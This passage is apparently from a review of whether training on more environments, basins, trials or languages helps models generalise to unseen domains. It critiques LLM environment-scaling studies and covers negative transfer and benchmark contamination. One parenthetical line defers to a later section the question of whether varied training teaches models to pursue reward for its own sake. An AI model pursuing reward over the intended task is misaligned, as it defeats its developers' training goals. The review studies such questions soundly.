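They trained four models on each set. One had 7 billion parameters and had only been pretrained. The other three had 1.5 billion parameters. Of these, one had been fine-tuned to reason, and two had already been trained with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. For all four models, accuracy on the held-out environments rose consistently as the training set grew from one environment to 256.

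Each training step used 128 problems, with 16 attempts at each, regardless of the number of environments. After 400 steps, a model had trained on 51,200 problems, which were all multiplications in the smallest set and averaged 200 per environment in the largest. Each environment can generate as many problems as needed, so the small sets could not run out. The comparison is therefore good evidence that adding new environments helps more than adding problems from old ones, at least on held-out puzzles from the same collection.

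The height of the curve is less certain, because there was only one set of each size. Using four models does not remove this uncertainty, since they all trained on the same sets. Multiplication may be an unusually poor choice for training on a single environment, and a logic puzzle might have led to better results. The set of four also covers a narrow range of problems, so the gain from four environments to 16 could come from the larger number or from including graph and logic problems for the first time.

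The largest training set, with 256 environments, also contains close relatives of the test environments. It includes SubsetSum, SkyscraperSumPuzzle and CountdownEqual, while the test environments include SubsetSumSequence, SkyscraperPuzzle and CountdownClose. None of these three relatives is in the smaller training sets. If a test environment has one close relative among the other 399 environments, a random set of 256 will include it 64% of the time, but a random set of 16 only 4% of the time. Part of the gain from 16 to 256 may therefore come from training on relatives. Zeng and colleagues could check this by separately scoring the test environments that have no close relatives in the training set.

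The runs shared a training setup but may have used different amounts of computation. The training method discards any problem on which all 16 attempts receive the same reward, and generates new ones until it has enough. A set with many problems that are too easy or too hard therefore takes more computation per step. Plotting the same scores against computing time would be useful.

All 400 environments also share one basic form, in which the model reads a question and writes an answer. By the definitions of Zhang and colleagues, adding such puzzles is arguably closer to task scaling than to environment scaling, since the model never gets new actions or new ways of observing. One team wrote all the questions and checking programs, and an answer in the wrong format usually receives the lowest reward. Some of the improvement may therefore be practice in following this team's instructions about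 format. (Whether varied training also teaches models to pursue reward for its own sake is a matter for a later section.)

Tests that other people wrote reduce the last concern. Zeng and colleagues trained one of the 1.5-billion-parameter models on all 400 environments and scored it on six public benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic. Its average rose by 3.37 percentage points after about 1,100 hours of computing on H100 chips. Continuing its original training, on about 136,000 problems from several fields, added only 0.49 points in 3,600 hours. So training on the puzzles also improved performance on other kinds of problems. But the original training had already stopped producing much improvement, and almost any good new data might have helped. Attributing the gain to the number of environments would require benchmark scores from models trained on fewer of them.

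### Agents that use software tools

*Agent-World* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested much larger numbers of environments. Each consists of a database and tools for reading or changing it, for example to check and book flights. AI agents built the environments from material on the web, and 1,978 of them, with 19,822 tools, passed the filters. Both the tools and their effects differ between environments, so this is environment scaling in the sense of Zhang and colleagues.

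One study trained models on 10, 100, 500, 1,000 and 1,978 environments and averaged their scores on four tests of tool use. The average rose from 18.4% with no environments to 38.5% with all of them, with smaller gains after 500. About half of that 20-point rise comes from a web search test, where the score rose from 7% to 47%. On a test with a Postgres database, it rose from 4.8% to 19.9%.

The starting figure of 18.4% is for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, before any of this training. The first step, from zero environments to ten, therefore measures the effect of training the model to use tools at all. Only the later steps test the effect of adding environments. Dong and colleagues do not state whether they kept the number of tasks or the amount of computation fixed, so the results of those steps may also reflect more data.

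The smaller gains after 500 environments do not show that the benefit is running out. The number of environments doubles more than five times between 10 and 500, but only about twice between 500 and 1,978. A score that rose by the same amount with every doubling would also look flatter after 500 on a linear scale. But each doubling costs a developer twice as much as the one before, so the practical conclusion may be the same.

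In *ENVFACTORY*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar but much shorter curve. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 on random sets of 50 and 75 environments and on their full collection of 85. Scores on the multi-turn part of BFCL-v3, a public test of tool use, rose at each step for all three models. They interpret the smaller gain from 75 to 85 as diminishing returns, but that step added only ten environments, compared with 25 in the step before, so a constant gain per environment would have produced the same pattern. If each environment kept all its tasks, the smallest set also had about 40% fewer tasks than the largest.

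Both studies used tests from other groups, which is an advantage over RLVE's main test. But a public test is held out only if no training environment imitates its tools. Both teams based their environments on real online services, and Dong and colleagues started partly from published descriptions of servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. One of their tests, MCP-Mark, covers well-known services of this type. The more environments a developer builds, the more likely one of them resembles a service in the test.

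Xu and colleagues also compared their models' average scores on four benchmarks with those of models that other teams had trained in their own environments.

| Source of environments | Environments | Training tasks | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| EnvFactory | 85 | 2,575 | 30.8 | 33.4 |
| EnvScaler | 191 | 11,572 | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| AWM | 526 | 3,315 | 25.5 | 28.7 |

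Training on the largest collection gave the lowest scores of the three, and the larger model scored slightly worse after it than with no training. The teams used different training methods as well as different environments, so the reason can't be determined from the table. But the results show that the number of environments is a poor guide when comparing collections from different builders. Some environments may contain errors, unrealistic requests or tools that hardly differ.

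A developer can also choose new training tasks according to where the model fails. Dong and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter model on 100 environments, generated more tasks for those where it did badly, and trained it further. Two rounds of this raised its score on the Postgres test from 29.5% to 38.1%. They did not compare this with an equal amount of untargeted training, so the gain may come from more training alone. The 100 environments are also no longer held out after the first round.

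### When one generator makes both the training set and the test

In *GUI-GENESIS*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) built imitations of the small apps that run inside the Chinese messaging service WeChat. A code-writing model created a separate web app for each task, with a built-in check of whether the agent had succeeded. Agents' performance on 149 other apps from the same generator improved as the number of training apps rose from 240 to 480 and again from 480 to 969.

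Each task has its own app, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of adding tasks from the effect of adding environments. The training and test tasks do not overlap, but a training task and a test task might still involve the same original app, such as one for ordering food. Cao and colleagues suggest that generating more apps could improve performance further. Three data points, each with about twice as many apps as the last, are too few to show whether performance will keep rising or is about to flatten.

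Their other results offer a rare measure of how much a shared generator inflates a model's score. They had people judge the agents on the same 149 tasks in the real apps. The table converts the percentages into tasks solved.

| Further training | Real apps | Generated apps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 58 |
| In real apps | 61 | 66 |
| In 969 generated apps | 63 | 73 |

Training in generated apps added 15 solved tasks in generated apps and eight in real ones. Training in real apps added eight in generated apps and six in real ones. This suggests that an agent partly learns patterns specific to the generator, such as its page layouts, and that this raises its score on tests from the same generator. The numbers are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Only the agent trained on the full set has a published score in real apps, so the learning curve covers only generated ones.

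### Robots with unfamiliar bodies

The unit is easy to define in one robotics study. In *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller to move simulated robots with up to 12 limbs in different arrangements. They trained it on 25, 50, 75 or 100 robots and tested it on 70 others with new limb arrangements. They kept another 32 robots for tuning.

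Performance on the new robots improved with the number of training robots, both on flat ground and on a slope. This agrees with a hypothesis Ai and co-authors proposed in 2025. Engwegen and colleagues averaged ten training runs for each number of training robots and gave 95% confidence intervals, which the language-model teams did not do for their curves. Those intervals account for chance in the choice of robots only if each run used a different selection.

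The benefit of more robots also depended on the controller. Engwegen and colleagues compared an existing network with a version that stores each limb's recent movements. This memory helps because the description of a robot omits some relevant details, such as how strongly one limb affects another, which a controller can infer from the movements. On the slope, the version with memory gained more from additional robots than the original did. A learning curve therefore depends on the model as well as the environments, and when one model stops improving as environments are added, another might still improve.

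The version with memory adapts to a new robot without further training, much as a language model adapts to information in its prompt. If varied training mainly improves this ability, a test that allows only one attempt may miss much of the benefit.

### Similar or varied river basins

None of the experiments described so far compared similar training units with the same number of varied ones. Kratzert, Gauch and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for river flow in *Never train a Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM) network on a single basin*, but they tested only on basins that were also in the training data.

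Kratzert and colleagues first divided 531 US basins at random into groups. They trained networks on each group, tested them on the same basins in another decade, and repeated this with groups of different sizes. Every basin appears in exactly one group of each size, so each point on the curve covers all 531 basins. There were 50 of the smallest random groups, with about 11 basins each, so one lucky or unlucky group could hardly affect the result. The researchers also tuned the hyperparameters for each grouping. In both respects their design is better than those of the language-model studies.

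The median score rose with group size up to 531 basins, with no sign of levelling off. Larger groups also contained more total years of data, so the curve combines the effect of more data with the effect of more basins. Shortening the records in the larger groups until every group had the same total number of days could separate the two effects.

They then grouped similar basins, using either 18 river regions or six clusters based on traits such as climate, soil and vegetation. Networks trained on these groups did better than networks trained on random groups of about the same size. But no grouping did as well on average as a single network trained on all 531 basins. For a basin with its own records, a large enough increase in data therefore outweighed the benefit of training only on similar basins.

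The low scores in the held-out Southwest suggest that the result could easily be the reverse for a basin that supplied no data. Kratzert and colleagues point out that their comparison doesn't measure the value of variety for basins without records. For AI systems, the comparison suggests choosing similar environments when the developer knows the deployment domain and can train on it. It provides little evidence about what to choose when the domain is unknown.

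The study also identifies one way that data from other basins help. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of numbers between −1 and 1, so the weights learned in training set a maximum flow it can predict. More than 6,000 daily flows in the test period exceeded the maximum when each basin had its own network, compared with only ten when one network was trained on all basins. Data from wetter basins had raised the maximum, so the network could predict floods larger than any in a basin's own training records. Adding more dry basins would not have done this, so here the range of the training units mattered as well as their number.

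### Who publishes the curves

In all four language-model studies, the team that measured the benefit of more environments had also built the environments. Finding no benefit would have weakened the case for the team's collection, and the team might have left that result out. Nobody knows how many such results remain unpublished. The concern about selective reporting also applies to the river study, which appeared as an opinion article in favour of training on many basins. It applies less to the robot study, because its main claim is about memory and the number of robots was a secondary question.

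An independent group could repeat the RLVE experiment, since Zeng and colleagues have released their code. One of their training runs takes 350 to 1,500 hours on H100 chips. Training on five random sets of each size (4, 16 and 64 environments) would take 15 runs, or roughly 5,000 to 23,000 hours. That is comparable to the 20,000 hours already spent on reinforcement learning for one of their starting models. With ten more runs, the group could compare training on sets of 16 closely related puzzles with training on sets of 16 spread over logic, graphs, calculus and other subjects, and score the resulting models on test environments unrelated to any in either kind of set.

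## Cases in which pooling many settings did not help

The learning curves for language models rise as developers add environments, but in several other studies, pooling more settings did not improve predictions for a new one, or made them worse. The causes and remedies differ across these studies.

### Five schizophrenia trials

In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to predict which patients with schizophrenia would be in remission, meaning they had at most mild core symptoms, after four weeks in a drug trial. They had data on 1,513 patients from five international trials: one of adults in their first episode, two of adults with chronic illness, one of older adults and one of teenagers. The 217 predictors included symptoms, psychiatric history, blood tests and the treatment given. Their main model was an elastic net,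 a regression that shrinks its coefficients to limit overfitting.

They scored the model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of remitting patients and the share of other patients that it classifies correctly. Guessing scores 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because a model that always predicted no remission would be correct for 66% of patients.

| Test data | Average balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
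|---|---|---|---|
| The patients used in training | 0.72 | 0.66–0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Other patients in the same trial | 0.60 | 0.56–0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients in another trial | 0.54 | 0.48–0.61 | 3 of 20 |
| Patients in the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50–0.58 | 2 of 5 |

Pooling four trials gave the model more patients as well as more settings, but its average score was no higher than after training on one trial. The pattern was the same with a random forest. Chekroud and colleagues registered their design before they received the data, so selective reporting is unlikely to explain the result.

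They offer three other explanations. The patients may differ too much between trials, although predictions were hardly better between the most similar trials. The trials may have recorded too little information, or left out relevant information such as patients' social circumstances. Outcomes may also depend on context, such as how a trial recruited and treated people. These features are constant within a trial, so a model trained on one trial can't learn their effects. Pooling four trials gives at most four values of each feature.

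Five trials are too few to decide between these explanations. There was also only one trial of teenagers and one of older adults, so a model tested on either had no training data from that age group.

### A simpler explanation

Two-thirds of the drop from 0.72 to 0.54 occurred within the trials, which suggests that the model had mostly learned noise. Hieronymus, Hieronymus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* that 217 predictors were too many for the 1,032 to 1,414 patients in the pooled training sets.

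They tested this on 18 trials from the same archive, including the original five. They drew training and test sets of the original sizes at random from all the patients, so that differences between trials could not explain a low score. With 33 predictors (30 symptom ratings, age, sex and treatment), the elastic net scored 0.58. When they added 184 columns of random numbers, it scored 0.54. A random forest's score fell from 0.61 to 0.53 when they added 104 such columns. Useless predictors alone can therefore produce the original result.

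Hieronymus and colleagues then combined five kinds of model, using only the 33 predictors. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.60 with 384 training patients to 0.63 with 4,384. On three further trials not used for training or tuning, it rose from 0.63 to 0.68. They also held out each of the 18 trials in turn, and 16 of the scores fell within the 95% range for random test sets of the same size. If the trials were interchangeable and the scores independent, two or more scores would fall outside that range about 23% of the time.

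This is good evidence that some relation between symptoms and remission carries over to new trials, at least those of the same two closely related drugs. It doesn't show that pooling trials helped, because Hieronymus and colleagues varied the number of patients, not trials. A score of 0.68 is also modest. If the model did equally well on both groups, it would misclassify about a third of each.

### One natural experiment in 142 census samples

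The study of family size by Dehejia and colleagues had far more units. It used 142 census samples, each from one country in one year, covering 61 countries in total, to repeat a natural experiment that the economists Angrist and Evans devised in 1998. Parents whose first two children are of the same sex are more likely to have a third, and the children's sex is close to random. The effect on having a third child averaged about 4 percentage points, but it was close to zero in sub-Saharan Africa and larger in richer countries.

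To find out when one sample predicts another, they estimated what they call an external validity function. For each pair of samples, they used one (the reference) to predict the effect in the other (the target), adjusting for differences in the women's traits, such as age and education. They subtracted the effect estimated in the target from this prediction, then plotted the error against the difference between the two samples in a country-level trait.

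The average error was close to zero when the two samples had the same average education, but about 10 points, more than twice the average effect, when they differed by one standard deviation. Error increased similarly with differences in income per head. Geographic distances below about 10,000 km had no clear relation to error.

The average error can be zero even when the errors for individual targets are large, since positive and negative errors cancel out. The function is also hard to estimate with few units. Dehejia and colleagues had more than 14,000 pairs, but they had to widen their standard errors because many of the pairs share the same samples.

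The advantage of country-level traits over individual ones depended on the outcome. For the effect on having a third child, both reduced the error, but country-level traits reduced it much more. For the effect on whether the mother worked, country-level traits greatly reduced the error, while individual traits had no visible benefit. This is partly because the censuses recorded few individual traits and one country-level trait, the share of women in work, is closely related to the outcome.

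Dehejia and colleagues also predicted each year's effects from earlier samples only, to mimic how evidence accumulates. One forecast was the plain average of all earlier effects. Another used only the earlier sample that best matched the target, according to a regression on trait differences. The matched forecast had much lower error. If the effect is 0 in poor countries and 8 points in rich ones, for example, the average of 4 is wrong in both.

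The matched forecasts needed many samples to become reliable, because the regression that picks the match estimates which differences matter from earlier samples. The average error in a given year ranged from −5 to 8 points over the whole period, but only from −3 to 2 points after 54 samples had accumulated, from 1985 onwards. This result supports weighting units by their relevance, but gives no reason to collect fewer of them. Some matches may also have been earlier censuses of the same country, which would make the task easier than predicting for a new country.

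Even with more than 100 samples, the forecast intervals were so wide that a new experiment was still needed, because the remaining variation between countries sets a minimum error that more samples cannot reduce.

The results also suggest where to collect new data. If a researcher can study only one country, a typical one predicts the rest best. The United States in 1980 predicted the other samples with the lowest average error. If the researcher already has data from many countries, Dehejia and colleagues recommend adding those whose traits differ most from the existing ones. An AI developer could choose the next training environment the same way if measurable traits of environments predict how well training carries over.

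### Signals that work in only one setting

Pooling cannot help if the relation between inputs and outcome is absent in the new setting. In *REVELIO*, Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to tell whether a person was doing an easy or a demanding version of a task. The researchers recorded the heart activity, eye movements, facial expressions and other signals of 83 people during a memory test, a driving simulation and two video games.

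Networks that used only facial expressions had an AUC of 0.88 for driving but 0.48 and 0.50 for the two games, about the same as guessing. Since faces carried no usable signal even for networks trained on the games, adding data from drivers would be unlikely to help. But the people or the recording conditions may have mattered more than the task, because on the memory test the AUC was 0.85 for participants in the driving study and 0.54 for those in the gaming study. If so, the right unit is the study rather than the task.

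When Oppelt and colleagues removed the target domain from training, performance fell sharply in some applications. Training on all domains, including the target, had seemed to help a great deal. In driving, it gave an AUC 0.36 higher than the average for networks trained on one other domain. But the full training set included other drivers, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety from the benefit of having data from the target domain.

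### Mathematics, code and puzzles

Negative transfer occurs when training on one domain lowers performance on another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports a large case in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning on different mixtures of subjects. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Training domains | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
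|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |

This round of training included no code for any model in the table, so in that sense code was an unseen domain. The model trained on both mathematics and puzzles scored about 19 points lower on code than the one trained on mathematics alone, and about 26 points lower than the one trained on puzzles alone.

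The drop may partly reflect the form of the answers rather than a loss of programming skill. Li and colleagues trained the same starting model on one type of puzzle and tested it with three templates, the fixed text placed around each question. Its score on one of the two coding tests was 3.0, 51.8 or 64.4, depending on the template. The choice of data within a subject also mattered. Training on an arithmetic game alone lowered the code average to 29.6, but adding other mathematics problems brought it back to 64.2. Because the scores vary this much and have no error bars, they are weak evidence that mathematics and puzzles conflict with code in general.

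Adding domains also lowered the score on puzzles, from 62.0 with puzzles alone to 55.2 when Li and colleagues added code and 49.8 when they added mathematics. However, training on all three domains gave the best average over the seven tests, at 56.6, compared with 50.9 for the best pair. Whether to add domains therefore depends on whether a developer wants a puzzle solver or a general assistant.

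The order of training can also hurt performance. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on sets of 5,000 problems from different subjects, either one subject after another or all mixed together.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each subject | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
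| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

The last three models were trained on the same subjects, so the poor scores in the third row come from the order in which the subjects were taught, not from a basic conflict between them. Mixing the subjects removed most of the harm. However, these scores are for subjects in the training data, so they provide little evidence about performance on a new subject.

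Yang and colleagues found that how much training helped on a new subject depended on the subject. Training on any one of four subjects raised the mathematics score by 18 to 26 points. The logic score rose from 21% to 98% after training on logic, but only to 26–33% after training on anything else. They suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining, which any reasoning practice could bring out, but had seen few logic problems of this kind. If so, a developer who tests only on mathematics will overestimate how widely training carries over.

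Other studies found little harm from mixing. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that training on six domains together usually matched or beat training on the target domain alone. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), a model trained on equal samples from three domains scored 2.7 percentage points higher overall than models trained on a single domain.

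A model can improve on average and still do worse on some problems. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares a model trained on several domains with one trained only on mathematics, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The multi-domain model did better on 16 problems and worse on 11, with three ties. A split at least this uneven would occur about 44% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely, so the comparison is better evidence that mixing domains helps on some problems and hurts on others than that it helps mathematics overall.

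Results for image classifiers are also mixed. In *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026), adding training domains usually reduced the gap between training error and error on an unseen domain, but the trend was erratic for photographs in one benchmark and weak for clip art in another. This gap is a doubtful measure of success because it also shrinks if the added domains raise training error by making the data harder to fit.

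### Too many languages for a small model

In multilingual models, the units are languages, and pooling too many can cause a problem that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Adding languages to a model of fixed size helps at first, but adding more can make the model worse at the languages it already had.

*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examines models that rewrite informal spelling in standard form. With 12 languages, performance fell by about 40% when each new language brought its own data, and by about 52% when the total amount of data stayed fixed. Lack of data therefore does not fully explain the decline. The design cannot separate the effect of having too few parameters from that of interference between languages.

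*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of model size. It studies models that read text as images, and keeps the data and computation for each language fixed. Adding languages lowered scores on all five benchmarks, and a larger model more than recovered the loss. But larger models usually do better anyway, so the decisive test is whether adding languages lowers scores less in the larger model.

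*English is Not All You Need* (2026) compares models of different sizes trained to call software functions in varying numbers of languages. A model with 0.6 billion parameters improved up to four or five training languages and then declined slightly, while models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters kept their gains. The smallest model did not decline in mathematics, so its limit depended on the task. *ATLAS* (2025), which fits a formula to many multilingual training runs, also finds only a mild penalty for adding languages, which extra parameters reduce more than extra data does.

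The weight given to each language can matter more than the number of languages. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model performed about as well in English when trained on 400 languages as on 25, as long as each language appeared in its natural proportion. Repeating the smallest languages more often brought in noisy text and worsened performance.

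### Telling the causes apart

A useful first step is to train a model on part of the target unit's own data and test it on the rest. If this model also does badly, pooling may not be the cause. The predictors may carry little information, or useless predictors may be obscuring the useful ones, as in the schizophrenia trials. For a language model, the researcher should also read some of the failed answers and try another template, in case the answers are right but in the wrong form.

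If the target's own model does well and the pooled one does not, the pattern of errors can narrow down the cause.

| Cause | What the results look like | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| No shared relation | The pooled model can't tell good outcomes from bad ones in the target | Fit new slopes on some target data. A new intercept alone won't help |
| Missing unit-level information | The model ranks cases well, but its predictions are all too high or all too low | Correct the level with a few target rows, or add traits of the units |
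| Too few units | Predictions change a lot when one training unit is left out | See whether error on held-out units still falls as units are added |
| Irrelevant units with equal weight | The most similar unit predicts better than the pool | Give similar units more weight |
| Too small a model | Scores on the training units themselves fall as units are added | Repeat the comparison with a larger model |

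Researchers can't separate the first two causes using balanced accuracy alone. Suppose a model assigns a recovery probability of 0.7 to every patient who will recover and 0.6 to every other patient, and predicts recovery when the probability is above 0.5. It predicts recovery for everyone, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5, even though it ranks every patient who will recover above every patient who won't. Subtracting 0.15 from each probability raises the balanced accuracy to 1. Researchers should therefore report both the AUC, which depends only on the ranking, and calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies.

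In schizophrenia, predicted risks could plausibly be too high or too low overall, since remission rates in the five trials ranged from 24% to 47%. *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications* describes a remission model for patients with established schizophrenia. Its average calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.23 when researchers applied it to patients in their first episode. The model had tended to underestimate the risk of non-remission in the original group, but overestimated it in the new one. Researchers could use new patients' records to correct such an error without building a new model, if the existing one still ranks patients correctly by risk.

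Several causes can also occur together. For example, a researcher with few units can't estimate which traits make units similar, and so can't weight them well. The researcher may then have to collect more units before trying to weight them.

These checks use outcomes from the target, so it no longer counts as unseen. A study with five trials soon runs out of unused trials.

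## Checking that a test domain was really absent from training

An economist who leaves Ghana out of a regression can check the list of countries to confirm that it isn't there. Outsiders can't do this for most large language models, because developers pretrain them on much of the public internet and rarely publish the text. Even a developer may not know whether trillions of words of training text include a particular kind of puzzle. The analogy with panel data fails here because "unseen" has one clear meaning for a country but can mean several things for an AI domain.

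### Three meanings of "unseen"

The table separates three claims, using Sudoku as the test domain.

| Claim | Meaning for Sudoku | Difficulty of establishing it |
|---|---|---|
| The items were absent | The model never trained on these particular grids | Easy if a program generates new grids |
| The domain was absent from later training | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning included no Sudoku | Easy for whoever ran that training |
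| The domain was absent from all training | Pretraining also included no Sudoku grids, rules or solving guides | Very hard for a model pretrained on web text |

Sudoku is comparable to the omitted country only if the third claim is true. If only the first is true, the test is like forecasting a new year for a country already in the data.

In the RLVE experiment, Zeng and colleagues made sure the second claim held for their held-out environments, and the generated problems were probably new too. But the third claim is almost certainly false, because all four starting models had been pretrained and puzzles like sorting and Sudoku are discussed at length online. One of the models had also been trained with reinforcement learning on data that included logic problems, so even the second claim holds for that model only in the latest round of training.

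The rising curve in that experiment therefore measures how much varied later training helps a model whose earlier training included text about the test domain. This is useful because most developers start from such a model. But the later training may mainly have taught the models to apply what they had learned from that text, in which case it would help less in a domain that the earlier training didn't cover.

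Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, tested how much earlier exposure matters by controlling all the training data. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic word problems set in different contexts, such as a zoo or a school. Pretraining included problems of 2 to 20 operations from one context. It included only two-operation problems from a second context, and the researchers varied the share of these problems. Reinforcement learning then used 200,000 problems, half from each context.

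When the second context made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the harder skills to it, even though half of the reinforcement learning problems used that context. When it made up 1%, the models improved greatly in that context, even on problems with 20 operations.

The result is good evidence that performance on a domain missing only from reinforcement learning can differ greatly from performance on one missing from all training. The 1% threshold is unlikely to carry over to large models. In a corpus of 10 trillion words, 1% would be 100 billion words, more than most subjects have. These small models were also trained only on word problems, whereas a large model trained on nothing about a firm's filing system has still been trained on text about invoices.

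### How much contamination raises scores

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination by giving models the first 60% of a mathematics problem and asking them to continue. The table shows the percentage of problems for which a model reproduced the rest word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
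| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 |

Qwen correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems without seeing the end of the question, but only 2% of those in LiveMathBench, which was released after the model. The most plausible explanation is that Qwen's pretraining data included many MATH-500 problems and their solutions.

This may explain why other researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen models' scores on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced the improvement with Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found little or none with a Llama model. They then generated long arithmetic expressions that could not have been in the pretraining data and trained Qwen on those. Correct rewards produced steady gains, while random rewards produced no reliable improvement. Some of the apparent gain on MATH-500 also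 came from the model adapting to the prompt template, since it had scored much better without the template before reinforcement learning.

They conclude that random rewards mostly helped the model recall what it had memorised. The evidence of memorisation is strong, but memorisation may not explain the whole effect, because being new is not the only way long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics. Either way, someone who trains a model on varied puzzles and sees its MATH-500 score rise could easily mistake better recall for transfer.

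The effect of contamination on scores depends heavily on how many copies of the test set are in the training data. For *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With up to ten copies, the models solved hardly any more problems than with none. With about 100 copies, which would be about 2% of the largest model's pretraining text, scores jumped to near the maximum. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero because the models had memorised the solutions without learning any mathematics.

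*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports that the effect of contamination grows as the contaminated text is repeated, and that a model can forget that text later in training. A few copies of a test in the training data may therefore do little harm, though larger models memorise more easily.

Reworded copies can be a bigger problem than exact ones because they are harder to find. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for tasks that matched a test item in content but not in wording. They found at least one match for every item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test.

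They then measured the effect on MuSR, a reasoning test with no such matches in the Olmo data they searched. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, of which 500 were reworded versions of half the MuSR items. On the other half, which was not in the fine-tuning data, these models scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher than models fine-tuned without the reworded items. A score can therefore be misleading even when the first claim in the table above is true.

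Spiesberger and colleagues call this a natural rate of contamination because each item had as many reworded copies per 10,000 examples as they estimated for an MBPP item. But MBPP consists of short Python exercises, which are unusually common in training data, so the effect on a typical test may be smaller. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained without the reworded items got worse during training.

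### Forecasting models and "zero-shot" tests

A time-series foundation model is pretrained on many series, such as electricity demand, traffic and rainfall, and then forecasts other series without further training. Developers call these forecasts "zero-shot" and present them as tests on unseen data. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 of these models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6%, or about 24, had not been used to train any of the models.

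One dataset of Australian electricity demand served as pretraining data for two models and as a zero-shot test for two others. Overlaps are also hard to detect because collections rename and rescale the same data. One electricity dataset appears as "Electricity" in two collections and as "ECL" in a third.

Even if developers leave a series out of pretraining, it can also leak through other series that record the same events. Meyer and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the US S&P 500 share index through the crash of early 2020. One version of the training data contained seven other share indices up to the end of 2020, and in the other version the indices stopped in December 2019. Neither version included the S&P 500. Up to the beginning of May, the network trained on the longer data had 12% less error on average and did better in eight of ten runs. After that, the two performed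 almost equally. The extra data from 2020 made up less than 1% of the training observations.

The best evidence about a released model suggests a much smaller effect. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, studied Chronos, whose developers have published its training files. They confirmed value by value that those files contained 299 stretches of daily rainfall, and compared these with 300 stretches from other gauges in the same network over the same years.

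Chronos did slightly worse on the rainfall it had trained on, apparently because those gauges were harder to forecast. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that any advantage from having trained on a gauge was less than 5.2% of the model's prediction loss, or 5.7% if neighbouring gauges are treated as related. They also added copies of some series to the training data of six models and continued the training. Five of the models needed between 8 and 80 exposures before they forecast the added series measurably better, and the sixth showed no effect after 320. In its original pretraining, Chronos had probably trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once.

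An earlier comparison of two versions of the forecasting model Moirai, which Meyer and colleagues summarise, found a large advantage for the version with leaked data, whose percentage error was 34 points lower for the largest models. But the two versions were pretrained on different collections, so other differences between the collections may explain part of the gap. The rainfall study isolates the effect of contamination better, though it covers only one variable and one family of models. It also does not measure any benefit from related weather data, because gauges outside the training files had neighbours inside them.

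### Searching the training data

If a developer has published the training data, a researcher can search it for the test domain. Spiesberger and colleagues converted 260 gigabytes of text into numerical vectors, which took about two days on eight H100 chips. They then had a language model judge the closest matches to each test item. The text included all of Olmo 3's later training data but only 1% of its pretraining data.

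A 1% sample of the training data is adequate for finding a domain but poor for finding a single test item. If 1,000 documents discuss a puzzle, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If a test item has ten copies, the sample will miss all ten about 90% of the time.

Searches by exact wording take less computation but miss most reworded duplicates. When Spiesberger and colleagues applied the filters that several developers use, no filter removed more than 6.5% of them. Olmo's reinforcement-learning data even contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a logic test on which the Olmo team had reported scores. Outsiders could find the error only because the data were public, and the team has since corrected it.

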